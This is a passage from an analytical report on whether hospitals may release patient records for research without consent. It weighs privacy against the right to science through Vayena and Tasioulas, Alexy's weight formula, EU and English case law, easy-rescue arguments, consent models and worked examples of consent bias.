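| Walker and colleagues | 2,217 adults in 2011 and 2,176 in 2014, from the same postal survey, complete answers only | 14.8% and 14.9% |
| Patel and colleagues | Between 2,050 and 2,123 US adults a year by telephone, 2012–14 | 7%, 8% and 5% |
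| Nong and colleagues | 2,029 US adults from a representative panel, May 2019, with a response rate of 66% | 27.5% |
| *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* | 7,738 US women, postal survey rounds from 2011 to 2018 | 10.8% |

Differences in how the questions were worded probably explain part of the gap. Nong and colleagues asked about concerns over "privacy or security" without mentioning the medical record, so someone who hid a problem for fear that a receptionist would gossip could also say yes. People may also admit less to an interviewer on the telephone than on paper.

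The figures don't show a clear trend either. The US health IT office published the telephone figure of 5% for 2014, but later gave 15% for the same year. *Individuals’ Perceptions of the Privacy and Security of Medical Records* (2021), the office's report with the later figure, also reported that the share had since fallen below 10%.

The surveys agree better on who withholds information. *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy* used the 2011–12 postal data and put the predicted share of people withholding information at 24% among those who rated their care fair or poor and 8% among those who rated it excellent. Nong and colleagues found that people who had experienced discrimination in health care had 3.7 times the odds of withholding information, after adjustment for trust, income, health and other factors. People with low trust in providers to use health information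 responsibly had 2.3 times the odds.

The type of record seems to matter less. Patel and colleagues found no significant difference between patients with paper records and those with electronic ones. In their surveys, the share of people concerned about the privacy of their records fell from 69% to 52% between 2013 and 2014, but withholding did not change significantly.

Interviews suggest that some patients withhold information because they worry about what the person in front of them will do with it. In *Potential for Bias in Social Needs Data Collection and Screening Activities*, a Florida physician described elderly patients who hid unlivable conditions at home because they wanted to stay there.

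All of these surveys questioned people at a single point in time, so they cannot show that worry makes people withhold information. They also do not show whether patients would say less if hospitals gave their records to researchers. Ploug's fear that they would is plausible, but testing it would require comparing what patients disclose before and after such a change, ideally with similar hospitals that did not share records as a comparison group.

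When patients withhold information, they leave gaps in the data. Agaku and colleagues found that current smokers had about twice the odds of withholding information as people who had never smoked. The survey did not establish what the smokers withheld, but if it was their smoking, the cancer team would be missing a known risk factor for pancreatic cancer. Nong and colleagues warn that if patients who have experienced discrimination disclose less, tools built from the records may serve them worse.

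### Privacy as a common good

A patient who speaks freely to her doctor can benefit other people as well as herself. Agaku and colleagues note that someone who conceals an infectious disease or relevant travel may put others at risk. Everyone, including people who would happily publish their own records, therefore has some stake in whether patients feel safe talking to doctors.

Vayena and Tasioulas make the broader claim that living in a society that respects privacy is a common good, meaning that it benefits everyone in the community in the same way, without one person's benefit reducing another's. They compare it to a shared language. In a culture of privacy, people tend not to ask personal questions of those they barely know. Someone who asks a new colleague about her fertility treatment violates no right, since she can decline to answer, but he has still behaved badly.

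They also think people may have duties to protect their own privacy. Their example is a student who posts his entire medical and romantic history online and ruins his chances of a job. He cannot violate his own rights, but he may still be acting wrongly, and a company that encourages him may share the blame.

A hospital could therefore respect every patient's right to privacy and still damage the culture that makes patients willing to talk. If staff swap stories in the lift about patients nobody could identify, they may violate no one's rights, but a visitor who overhears them may become more careful about what she tells her own doctor.

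## How the two rights can be made to fit together

The hospital group seems to have duties both to its patients, who have a right to privacy, and to the cancer team, which can demand at least a fair hearing. One way to fit the two rights together is balancing, which treats them as in real conflict and decides case by case which outweighs the other, usually by a proportionality test. Another is specification, which works out what duties each right contains, given other rights and what is feasible, so that the duties seldom clash.

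If the hospital releases a patient's record without asking her and justifies this by balancing the two rights, it has to tell her that she had a right and something else outweighed it, whereas if it specifies what each right covers, it can tell her that her right never covered this use of her record. Courts and UN bodies mostly balance, while Vayena and Tasioulas defend specification.

### The case for specification

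Vayena and Tasioulas don't number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A human right consists of duties, not of the interests behind it.
2. A duty exists only if people can carry it out and it isn't unduly burdensome, given everything else that matters, including other people's rights.
3. Duties are stringent, so other considerations (including other duties) override them only in exceptional cases.
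4. Two human rights therefore cannot impose duties that regularly clash. If they seem to, someone has described at least one of the duties wrongly.
5. So one cannot settle what privacy requires first and then turn to science. One has to work out the duties of both rights together.
6. Most of the apparent conflict then disappears, and what remains arises only in something like an emergency.

No one seems to have published a detailed reply to this argument, so the objections below are this report's own unless attributed to a named critic.

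Tasioulas uses a kidney transplant to show that an interest doesn't always create a duty. Someone with failing kidneys has an enormous interest in a stranger's spare one, but the stranger does nothing wrong by keeping it, because a duty to give it up would be too burdensome. Most people would say that the patient's right to life never included a claim to the stranger's kidney, not that the stranger's claim to his own body outweighed that right.

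The claim that duties are stringent is more open to dispute. Vayena and Tasioulas defend it by appealing to the purpose of rights. If a hospital could set privacy aside for any promising study, privacy would be one factor among many, and calling it a right would add little. A supporter of balancing can agree that rights should be hard to outweigh and still think they are outweighed fairly often, particularly when they conflict with other rights.

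Even if the argument succeeds up to this point, it doesn't show that the hospital should release anything. Vayena and Tasioulas compare fitting the two rights together to solving a simultaneous equation with several variables, but such equations can have more than one solution. The duties would also fit together if the right to science covered only research on the records of people who had agreed to it. To reach their conclusion about health data, they need a reason to narrow the duties of privacy instead.

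### Control at the point of use

Vayena and Tasioulas conclude, partly for practical reasons, that the duty to give patients control over their data has changed. Patients cannot control every movement of their data through a modern health system, and nobody can have a duty to give them control that is impossible. Barring researchers from any data that patients do not control would block much of the research that the right to science is meant to protect.

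According to Vayena and Tasioulas, new technology can affect duties in two ways. Sometimes it changes only the means of carrying out a duty. A state that must publish its laws, for example, can now put them online. Technology can also change what a duty requires, by altering what is possible or how much it costs. They put digital privacy in the second group. They accept a 2013 UN resolution's affirmation that people's offline rights "must also be protected online", but deny that the same right always brings the same duties.

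They also argue that patients don't need exclusive control over their data to be safe from discrimination or stigma. A law that punishes an employer for acting on a worker's diagnosis might protect her better than a consent form, and they doubt that consent always protects such interests. They would therefore place the duties "downstream", where researchers use the data, rather than where hospitals collect the data or authorise their use.

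In his 2016 lecture, Tasioulas listed four conditions that could permit the use of data without prior authorisation:

- The research is socially valuable, and the community shares its benefits fairly.
- Researchers avoid queries that create excessive risks. If a query does produce risky information, they don't release it to anyone who might use it to harm the person concerned.
- Researchers are fully open about how they use the data and what they do as a result.
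- The law punishes or otherwise deters discrimination, possibly by compensating its victims.

The cancer team could meet the openness condition by publishing its plan, queries and results. Fair sharing would be harder to guarantee, since the team may not control the price of any resulting test. Protection against discrimination depends on the legislature. The list leaves out security against outsiders, although a single leak of a million histories could defeat the purpose of the other conditions. Tasioulas called the proposal only a sketch, and the hospital would have to add a lot to it before using it as a policy.

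### Whether an overridden right calls for compensation

Vayena and Tasioulas have another argument against saying that research justifiably overrides privacy. A state that seizes someone's property in a war may act rightly, but it owes the owner compensation. If the hospital overrode its patients' rights, it presumably owes them something too. Vayena and Tasioulas expect many people to find that comparison counter-intuitive, and take this as a sign that no right was overridden.

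The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a well-known example of the same pattern in 1978. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He was right to do it, but most people think he should pay the owner for the damage. When a person's right gives way, that person is still owed something. Vayena and Tasioulas think a patient is owed nothing comparable when a researcher analyses their medical record under proper conditions.

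There are other reasons why nobody pays patients, though. Each patient's loss may be so small that working out the payment would cost more than the payment itself. Patients also stand to gain from the research, unlike the cabin's owner, who gets nothing from the fire. And the law doesn't always require compensation when a right is limited. When the European Court of Human Rights decides that a state had good enough reason to interfere with someone's privacy, it finds no violation and awards no damages, even though it still counts the state's action as an interference.

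Compensation also need not be money. If the hospital had overridden a patient's right, one might expect it to tell her what it had done and make sure she shared in the benefits. Tasioulas already asks for openness and fair sharing. Those duties could have other justifications, but they are also what one might owe a person whose right one had overridden. The compensation argument therefore supports specification only weakly.

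### Limitation clauses in human rights law

Human rights law usually allows states to limit a right under certain conditions. Article 4 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* sets conditions for limiting the right to science. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also requires any limit to be proportionate and to leave the right's minimum core obligations intact.

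The Committee accepts that, to protect the dignity, integrity and consent of the people involved, states may need to limit how researchers work. But it places a strict burden of justification on states that limit what researchers may study. A government could therefore defend a rule requiring the cancer team to work on coded records much more easily than a ban on studying whether addiction makes the cancer more likely.

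The EU has its own clause on limiting rights, Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies to every right in the Charter, including the rights to private life and data protection. The law must provide for any limit, and the limit must respect the essence of the right. It must also be proportionate, meaning it is necessary and genuinely serves either a general interest that the EU recognises or the rights and freedoms of others.

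The reference to essence puts part of each right beyond balancing. According to the Charter's official explanation, the wording follows earlier judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to allow interference "undermining the very substance" of rights. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. A law that let anyone read any patient's file would probably fail for a similar reason, however much research it made possible.

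The two clauses can apply to the same dispute. If a country requires consent for every study of health records, its government has to justify limiting the right to science under Article 4, while if it lets hospitals release the records without consent, it has to justify limiting privacy under Article 52. The patients, records and study could be the same in both cases, but whoever challenges the law decides which limit the government has to justify. The Charter also protects the freedom of scientific research but contains no right to share in its benefits, so an EU court would probably treat those benefits as a general interest.

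Molnár-Gábor wants EU courts to give the right to science more weight than that. She points out that patients have both rights, since they may one day need a treatment that research on other people's records made possible. She therefore calls the weighing of these rights "multipolar". For example, a patient with a rare disease might lose more from a rule that protects their privacy too strictly than from one that protects it too little.

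Molnár-Gábor applies this to the General Data Protection Regulation. She reads the regulation as the legislature's general balance between competing rights, which courts and officials refine in particular cases. Many other commentators read it as a general ban on processing personal data, with exceptions. Her reading comes fairly close to specification, because the legislature decides what data holders owe before any request arrives.

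Under English confidentiality law, more depends on the individual case. *Confidentiality, public interest, and the human right to science* (Dove, 2023) describes *W v Egdell* (1990), which involved a man held in a secure hospital after he had killed five people. When he sought a conditional discharge, his lawyers commissioned a report from a psychiatrist, Dr Egdell, who said the man's long-standing interest in explosives needed attention. The man withdrew his application and his lawyers withheld the report, so Egdell sent it to the hospital without permission. The Court of Appeal weighed the public interest in confidentiality against the public interest in safety, and approved the restricted disclosure.

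The public has an interest in confidentiality as well as in disclosure, because everyone benefits from a health service that keeps secrets. Dove thinks the right to science could act as a "buttress" for disclosure without consent, but only for research into serious, imminent threats to the general population, such as a pandemic. Routine studies would still need consent or approval under a separate statute. On his account, the right would do little to help the cancer team in an English court, because pancreatic cancer is deadly but is not that kind of threat.

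Scholars of the right to science also tend to speak of balancing. Harris and Wyndham present human rights as a framework for balancing competing values when researchers share data. *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health*, the introduction to a collection of papers, calls some disagreement over the balance inevitable.

### The weight formula

A full proportionality test has three parts, which the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy calls suitability, necessity and proportionality in the narrower sense. The cancer team's request passes the suitability test if hospital records could help to answer the team's question. It fails the necessity test if a less intrusive method, such as using fewer records or removing the free-text notes, would work as well. If it passes both tests, someone still has to decide whether the expected benefit justifies the remaining intrusion.

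The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that there are no rational standards for this last step, so judges weigh rights arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, replied that courts can give reasons for grading an interference as light, moderate or serious, and can then compare the grades.

His main example concerns the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay the officer 12,000 marks, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with free expression. It judged the injury from "born Murderer" to be moderate at most, because the phrase was part of a running joke about people's names. That remark therefore could not justify the damages. The court considered "cripple" a serious breach of the officer's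 rights and let the award stand for that remark.

Alexy expressed the structure of such judgments as a formula. With privacy as right 1 and science as right 2, it reads:

W = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

- **I₁** is how severely the study would interfere with privacy. **I₂** is how severely refusing the study would interfere with the right to science. Light counts as 1, moderate as 2 and serious as 4.
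- **W₁** and **W₂** are the abstract weights of the two rights, meaning their importance apart from any particular case. Alexy's example of a difference is that the right to life weighs more than a general freedom to act as one likes. If the weights are equal, they cancel out.
- **R₁** and **R₂** are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Alexy gives 1 to assumptions that are reliable, ½ to those that are plausible and ¼ to those that are merely not evidently false.
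- **W** is the weight of privacy relative to science in this case. Above 1, privacy prevails. Below 1, science does.

Suppose the team would see only coded records on the hospital's own computers. The intrusion would then be slight but certain, because it happens as soon as the team opens the files. The benefit could be very large, but nobody knows yet whether the early signs exist. With equal abstract weights, the privacy side comes to 1 × 1 and the science side to 4 × ¼, so W is 1, a tie. The table shows how the result changes with the facts.

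| The request | Privacy side | Science side | W | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded records, speculative benefit | 1 × 1 | 4 × ¼ | 1 | Neither |
| Coded records, after a pilot study has made the benefit plausible | 1 × 1 | 4 × ½ | ½ | Science |
| Named records, speculative benefit | 2 × 1 | 4 × ¼ | 2 | Privacy |

According to Alexy, a tie means that balancing does not settle the case and leaves room for discretion, which affects how courts and legislatures divide their powers. A constitutional court that found a tie here would presumably uphold either a law that allowed the study or one that forbade it.

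The tie depends heavily on the numbers assigned to severity. If the scale were 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4, the same request would give 1 ÷ (3 × ¼), or about 1.33, and privacy would prevail. On a scale of 1, 3, 9, it would give about 0.44, and science would prevail. The result can change even when everyone's judgment of the study stays the same, because "light", "moderate" and "serious" only rank interferences and don't measure how far apart they are.

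Alexy makes the numbers rise steeply so that rights become disproportionately harder to limit as an interference gets worse. In a nine-step version of the scale, where each step doubles the last, life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street gives a weight of 256 in favour of freedom. This is a good argument for a steep scale, but it doesn't show that each step should be exactly twice the one before. He says that the real premises are judgments and that the numbers only illustrate how those judgments relate.

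The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe. Alexy applied it to a case in which the German court had upheld a ban on cannabis while accepting that the evidence for the ban was only plausible. Even if the danger to public health was serious, the case for the ban weighed no more than 4 × ½, or 2. The court must therefore have regarded the ban as at most a moderate interference with liberty, although it hadn't said so. Similarly, a hospital that releases named records for a speculative study must think either that the intrusion is light or that science generally matters more than privacy, and it can be asked to defend that view.

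### Whether specification hides the same trade-off

Specification avoids the arithmetic, but it may still involve weighing, because a duty can be "unduly burdensome" only in comparison with something. In Vayena and Tasioulas's example of the police officer, the comparison is with the crimes that would go undetected.

The kidney example makes this easy to miss, because the stranger who would have the duty is also the one who would have to undergo surgery and lose an organ. In the cancer study, the hospital's duty to keep its files closed hardly burdens the hospital. The loss would fall on future patients, whose cancer would be found later. If a loss to third parties can cancel a duty, somebody has to compare that loss with what the duty protects, which is very close to what a judge does in the last step of a proportionality test. Vayena and Tasioulas themselves write that circumstances affect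 "how we should balance various ethical considerations".

Specification still differs from case-by-case balancing in when the weighing happens. A specified duty applies to a whole class of cases, so a patient can find out in advance that the hospital may release coded records for approved research but never named ones. Under case-by-case balancing, she would have to wait for a committee to decide on each study. This difference shrinks when a legislature does the balancing and writes the result into a general rule.

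The two approaches also differ on what the patient lost. If Dr Egdell justifiably overrode his patient's right, the patient still lost something. If the duty of confidentiality never covered evidence of such a danger, the patient lost nothing he had a right to. But both approaches can accept the court's result, and the patient would have received no damages under either.

A more serious worry is that specification could let small benefits add up until they cancel a duty. If slightly shorter waiting times for a million people counted as a burden of keeping files closed, the right to privacy would protect very little. Vayena and Tasioulas could limit this by counting only burdens that affect other people's rights, an approach suggested by their remark that detecting crime also protects human rights. A hospital could then cite the late detection of a lethal cancer as a burden of keeping files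 closed, but not the loss of income from selling records for marketing. This limit would still require comparing serious interests, so specification only moves the trade-off to an earlier stage.

### When data holders make privacy infeasible

If a duty lapses once it becomes infeasible, an organisation might escape it by making it infeasible. Suppose a hospital buys a computer system that cannot record a patient's objection to research. It could argue that it has no duty to respect objections because it has no way to do so. A company that had copied its customers' health data to hundreds of business partners could make a similar excuse when a customer asked for the data back.

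Vayena and Tasioulas's test of feasibility partly settles whether a hospital is excused from recording objections because its software cannot do so. They judge feasibility by "the current and foreseeable state of technological capacities", and a duty must be generally possible for those who bear it. If other hospitals can record objections, this hospital could too, so its choice of software does not excuse it. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *I v. Finland*, where it counted the lack of a full access log against the state.

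This answer works less well when a whole industry behaves the same way. If every supplier sold systems that could not record objections, hospitals could truthfully say they had no way to record them. The argument that better software was foreseeable becomes less convincing when the old design is built into thousands of hospitals and replacing it would take money from patient care. The duty may then have become unduly burdensome because of choices the suppliers and hospitals made themselves.

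Tasioulas accepts that people can lose rights as circumstances get worse. He suggests that climate change might one day make it impossible to secure an adequate standard of living for everyone, leaving at best a right to subsistence. He doesn't discuss what those who caused the change would owe. A debtor who gambles away his money may be unable to pay, but he has still wronged his creditor and must pay if he later can.

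Specification needs a similar rule for privacy. This rule could include a duty not to destroy the means of protecting patients and a duty to restore those means where possible. These duties would be feasible before the hospital bought its software, when they would matter most. Vayena and Tasioulas's account does not rule them out. Without them, the people with the most power over the digital environment could also decide how much privacy others have a right to.

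### Access that harms no one

Protection at the point of use addresses what might happen to a patient after someone sees her record, but not her interest in keeping people out of the record altogether. Vayena and Tasioulas therefore have to show that this interest doesn't always create a duty.

Vayena and Tasioulas imagine a study, perhaps in genomics, that yields groundbreaking knowledge by linking and analysing health data. The study either eliminates identification and the resulting harms or has mechanisms to remedy any harm that occurs. They find it plausible that the researchers have no duty to the people whose data they use to refrain from using it. In their view, the common good of health knowledge can limit the right to privacy in this way.

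Tasioulas replies that it is implausible to think autonomy so valuable that people must respect it "no matter how great the potential gains" from research. Few people would disagree if the gain were a cure for a common cancer and the intrusion were a computer counting coded records.

But someone who cares about autonomy can take a less extreme position and say that researchers have a duty to ask for consent, which only a very large and likely benefit overrides. Most studies don't promise groundbreaking knowledge. They check whether an earlier result holds up, or find that a suspected sign predicts nothing. Tasioulas's question shows that the duty has limits, but it doesn't settle whether the duty applies to ordinary research.

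Tasioulas's own kidney example creates a difficulty here. However great the sick person's need, the stranger has no duty to give up his kidney, so large gains to others don't always override a person's claim to decide for himself. Tasioulas can reply that surgery is a heavy burden and the use of a coded record is a light one. Some philosophers go further and argue that people have a duty to help others when the burden is light, which would bear directly on whether patients may refuse the use of their records. Tasioulas's reply is reasonable, but it depends on how much the intrusion burdens the patient, and a patient who regards her psychiatric history as the most private thing she has may not agree that the burden is light.

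Access to health data can matter legally even when it does no harm. Dove explains that in England, a person can misuse confidential information merely by looking at a patient's notes on purpose, without telling anyone. Courts have also moved away from requiring proof of detriment. Disclosing anonymised information may be acceptable, however, because it would not trouble a reasonable person's conscience. English law therefore gives considerable weight to whether the reader can identify the patient.

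That suggests a more limited conclusion than Tasioulas's. The neighbour who looks up a named file out of curiosity violates a duty even if he does no harm. Vayena and Tasioulas can agree, since his curiosity serves no common good. When researchers analyse data that they cannot connect to anyone, the interest in keeping people out is weak, and a valuable study can plausibly defeat it. The disputed cases fall between these two, where researchers need identifiable records and promise not to misuse them. In those cases, patients' interest in autonomy seems strong enough to support at least a duty to tell them and to have a good reason for not asking their permission.

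### Who sets the threshold

Tasioulas admits that his reply does not settle how great the potential gains must be before patients are no longer owed a veto. He calls this a political question as well as a moral one, and says it needs a democratic decision because a philosopher cannot settle it alone. When Alexy's formula produces a tie, the legislature likewise has discretion to decide.

A democratic decision has advantages over leaving the matter to each hospital, because legislators can hear from patients and researchers, publish their reasons and change the rule if it works badly. Some have since written controls on the use of health data into statute. But people with stigmatised conditions are usually a minority, and they have the most to lose from a leak. A healthy majority might accept that risk on their behalf in return for cheaper research. Human rights are supposed to protect people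 against such decisions, so a vote can settle the threshold only within limits that the majority cannot remove. The essence of a right is one such limit in EU law. Tasioulas's four conditions could serve as others, but only if a court could enforce them.

A vote also gives a patient no control over her own record. Parliament could restore some control by letting her opt out, which might also make her more willing to accept a rule she had voted against. Tasioulas objects even to an opt-out if many people would use it, because the missing records could bias the research.

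## Whether patients must be asked, and what refusals do to research

Tasioulas wants to limit patients' control over their records, but he doesn't claim that they owe researchers anything. Some philosophers argue that a patient does have a duty to let researchers use her record if it could help to save lives at almost no burden to her. If they are right, a hospital that didn't ask her would be taking only what she ought to give.

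### The argument from easy rescue

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, start from an example by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it means muddy clothes. They draw from this a general rule that a person ought to act when doing so burdens them little and benefits someone else greatly. The rule also covers small contributions from many people, so if everyone could post a few millilitres of blood and this would end a shortage, everyone ought to do it.

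They think most research on health records fits this rule. The patient doesn't have to do anything, so the main downside for her is the added risk that someone will steal or leak her record and use it to harm her. Refusing wouldn't remove most of that risk, because the hospital keeps the record either way.

One estimate of the risk of a data breach is based on the US government's list of breaches affecting 500 or more people. From the end of 2009 to April 2016, healthcare providers accounted for an average of 68,735 breached records a year. In a population of 318.9 million, that is a yearly risk of about 0.02% per person, compared with about 0.7% for injury on American roads.

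The 0.02% is clearly a yearly figure in the original, and Ploug also gives it as one. Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, instead presents it as the risk for the whole period from 2009 to 2016, which would have been about 0.14% at that yearly rate.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues call their estimate very rough. Few of the breaches were related to research, so the figure probably overstates the risk that research adds. It also leaves out breaches at companies that manage data for providers. With those included, the average was about 1.07 million records a year, or 0.33% of the population. Leaving them out is reasonable only if research doesn't require copying records to such a company. The figure also predates the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, in which criminals obtained data on roughly 190 million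 people.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would let a valuable study go ahead without consent if the risk were minimal. If the risk were higher, perhaps because the study concerned suicide attempts, the team would first have to reduce it, for example by working inside a secure facility. If that failed, the team would have to ask patients for consent wherever it could. A national authority would decide the hard cases, and public funds would compensate anyone harmed by a breach, without requiring proof of fault.

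Even if a patient ought to share her record, a hospital may not be entitled to use it without asking. Most people think the rich ought to give to charity, but a charity that took their savings without permission would be stealing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that societies already impose burdens for the common good, such as taxes, jury service and quarantine. But legislatures impose those burdens, so the comparison supports a law on health records better than it supports a hospital acting on its own.

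### Ploug's reply

Ploug objects that this isn't a duty of rescue. Singer's duty is to prevent harm, whereas the rule that Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose covers any large benefit that requires only a small sacrifice. By that standard, Ploug says, a passer-by might have to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child bathing in the pond. He is right about the wording, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues could easily limit their rule to preventing harm, and a late diagnosis of pancreatic cancer is plainly a harm.

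Ploug also doubts that sharing a record prevents much harm, since even a useful result may take years to reach patients, if it ever does. Giving blood or paying for famine relief would more certainly help someone. Since Singer's duty is to prevent as much harm as possible, he sees no reason why it should require sharing records in particular. However, a patient who shares her record can still give blood. The alternatives would count against sharing only if she couldn't do both.

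The philosopher Patricia Greenspan has a narrower view of rescue, which Ploug finds no more helpful to researchers. She limits the strict duty to accident victims whom one comes across and nobody else can help. Beyond that, people have an "imperfect" duty to help others, which lets them choose whom to help and how much. Research on records falls under the imperfect duty because it mostly helps future patients. On this view, a patient who supports a hospice but doesn't share her record has done nothing wrong.

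Greenspan accepts that the state may collect taxes to organise help, which raises the question of why it may not collect records too. Ploug answers that money is impersonal, while a record reveals things about the patient and contributes directly to a particular study. Sharing a record therefore expresses more support for the study's aims than paying tax does, and makes the patient more responsible for the outcome. This is a good argument on behalf of someone with religious objections to contraception research, but it is weaker for the cancer study, where one record in a million hardly affects the result and few people would object to the aim.

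Ploug's longest objection is that Porsdam Mann and colleagues consider too few harms. Besides lost trust and stigma, he mentions medicalisation, in which people come to see ordinary activities mainly in terms of health. Research on obesity, for example, might make someone worry about dinner with friends. He adds that research can widen inequality. Of the 1,556 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2004, only 21 were for malaria, tuberculosis and the most neglected tropical diseases.

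As with stigma, a patient could not escape most of these harms by refusing, because they come from a study's results. Ploug answers that asking patients gives them a chance to notice a harmful study, refuse and persuade others to do the same. He also argues that a research ethics committee cannot know how each patient would weigh the risks.

### A civic duty to help build medical AI

Müller considers three arguments that citizens have a duty to share their records for medical AI, such as software that learns to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays.

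Müller rejects the argument from rescue because the person who shares a record rescues no one. A doctor may later save a life with the software, but the patient supplied her data long before the emergency. He accepts that governments might have a duty to support life-saving technology, but says citizens could contribute through taxes or in other ways. That reply is less convincing, because money alone cannot train software that has to learn from records.

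The second argument is that sharing has low risks and high benefits. Müller objects that an average risk hides who bears it. Someone whose data sit in several badly protected databases is more exposed than the average suggests, and the average says nothing about how serious a leak would be for her. He also counts harms from using the software, such as wrong treatment advice, and doubts that everyone would benefit. In his view, a project can create a duty to share records without consent only if it meets seven conditions:

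1. The combination of data makes it hard to re-identify anyone.
2. Security makes breaches improbable.
3. The developers use only the data they need.
4. The software is unlikely to discriminate against people or endanger them.
5. Every citizen can benefit from the software and the knowledge behind it, without legal or economic barriers.
6. The developers are open about how they use the data and build the software.
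7. Nobody can reuse the data for another purpose without consent.

Müller believes very few projects would qualify. His conditions overlap with Tasioulas's four, particularly on openness and shared benefits, but his concern when patients are obliged to help, while Tasioulas's concern when researchers may go ahead. So a project could fail Müller's test and still be permissible.

Some of his objections also seem aimed at the wrong stage. If software might give bad advice, regulators should test it before doctors use it, and withholding records could make the advice worse. Müller replies, correctly, that missing records are only one of many sources of error, but that doesn't make them unimportant.

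The third argument is that records are a public resource because public money pays for collecting and organising them. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen adds that doctors already learn from past patients without asking them. Müller answers that patients help to produce the data, and that the same reasoning would let private companies claim whatever they had collected. A leaked diagnosis cannot be taken back, unlike misused tax money, which a government can repay. A doctor's memory also differs from a database, which many people can search and combine with other data.

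Müller proposes a civic responsibility instead of a duty. Citizens would discuss which projects deserve support, and patients might then act responsibly by sharing data with one project and refusing another. This respects people's judgment, but it leaves open what a hospital should do about the many patients who never join the discussion.

Later writers seem to have restated the two positions more than they have answered Müller. Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, summarise his case in a literature review. On the other side, Richter and Krawczak (2024), in *How to Elucidate Consent-Free Research Use of Medical Data*, argue that asking for consent produces low and unequal rates of agreement. They think countries could allow research without consent if they taught people more about how researchers use health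 data.

The review *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health* contains another argument, that patients are free riding if they benefit from research on other people's records but withhold their own. This seems stronger than the argument from rescue because it doesn't depend on any one record saving a life. But patients can hardly avoid benefiting from past research, and they may not owe anything for a benefit they never chose. If only a few people withhold their records, the research can continue without them, so the unfairness is a weak reason to force them to share.

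### Five ways of asking

Ploug defends the patient's right to choose without insisting on a particular form of consent. The main forms differ greatly in what they require of patients and researchers.

| Model | What the patient does | What the researchers or hospital do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | Reads about one study and agrees or refuses | Contact every patient again for each new study | It is expensive, and patients who don't reply are left out |
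| Broad consent | Agrees once to a range of future research | Keep each study within that range | She cannot know exactly what she is agreeing to |
| Dynamic consent | Follows studies online and changes her choices when she likes | Run the system, send requests and answer questions | It takes time and requires internet access |
| Meta consent | Chooses in advance how she wants to be asked about each type of research | Record these preferences and follow them | It is complicated, and many people may never state a preference |
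| Opt-out | Does nothing unless she objects | Inform everyone, make refusal easy and remove the records of those who object | She may be silent because she never heard about it |

Under meta consent, which Ploug developed with Søren Holm, a patient could give broad consent to university research on cancer but choose to be asked separately about any study that involved her psychiatric notes. She would get fewer requests than under specific consent and have more control than under broad consent.

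Giving patients more control can also burden them. Maris and colleagues held two workshops in the Netherlands with patients, doctors, data officers and AI developers. Participants suggested letting patients decide which parts of their records researchers could use, but some worried that repeated requests would overburden patients, especially for studies that offered them no direct benefit.

A research ethics committee can sometimes waive consent. The 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, allows exceptions where consent "would be impossible or impractical to obtain". *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?* (Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2022) found four meanings of "impractical" in 42 articles. Asking for consent might demand too much of researchers, invalidate the results, harm the patient or be meaningless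 to her.

Laurijssen and colleagues accept that a team cannot ask people it cannot trace, but they say researchers must try to build systems that make asking feasible, even if that is hard. The cancer team could therefore get a waiver more easily for dead patients than for living ones, whom the hospital might have asked when they registered.

They don't count invalid results as impracticality. In their view, if requiring consent makes a study invalid, the study has less social value. This could make a valuable question impossible to answer, because the study would be forbidden unless researchers asked for consent, and asking would make it worthless. *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* compares such a strict view of consent to the law that makes Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey orders even if obeying destroys them.

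The Dutch code of conduct for health research takes the opposite approach and normally requires consent, but it makes an exception if asking would produce a low or selective response that researchers could not correct for (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023, *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*). The research must be in the public interest, and patients can still object.

### How refusals distort results

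Consent bias arises when the people who agree differ from those who refuse in a way that changes the result. Suppose 5.5% of the hospital group's million patients have a certain condition. Half of them agree to a study, compared with 80% of everyone else. The team receives records from 27,500 patients with the condition and 756,000 without it, and concludes that about 3.5% of patients have it. If the team asked ten million patients and the same shares agreed, it would reach the same wrong estimate with more confidence.

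Refusals can also distort the observed link between an exposure, such as smoking, and a disease. Researchers often measure such links with an odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association. In the invented example below, smokers with cancer are less willing to take part than anyone else.

| Group | All patients | Share who agree | Patients in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with cancer | 200 | s₁₁ = 0.5 | 100 |
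| Smokers without cancer | 100,000 | s₁₀ = 0.8 | 80,000 |
| Non-smokers with cancer | 100 | s₀₁ = 0.8 | 80 |
| Non-smokers without cancer | 100,000 | s₀₀ = 0.8 | 80,000 |

Among all patients, the odds of cancer are 200 to 100,000 for smokers and 100 to 100,000 for non-smokers, so the true odds ratio is 2. In the study, the odds are 100 to 80,000 and 80 to 80,000, which gives a ratio of 1.25. The general formula is:

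observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) / (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

In this case, the fraction is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8), or 0.625. Smoking doubles the odds of this cancer, but the study would find only a 25% increase.

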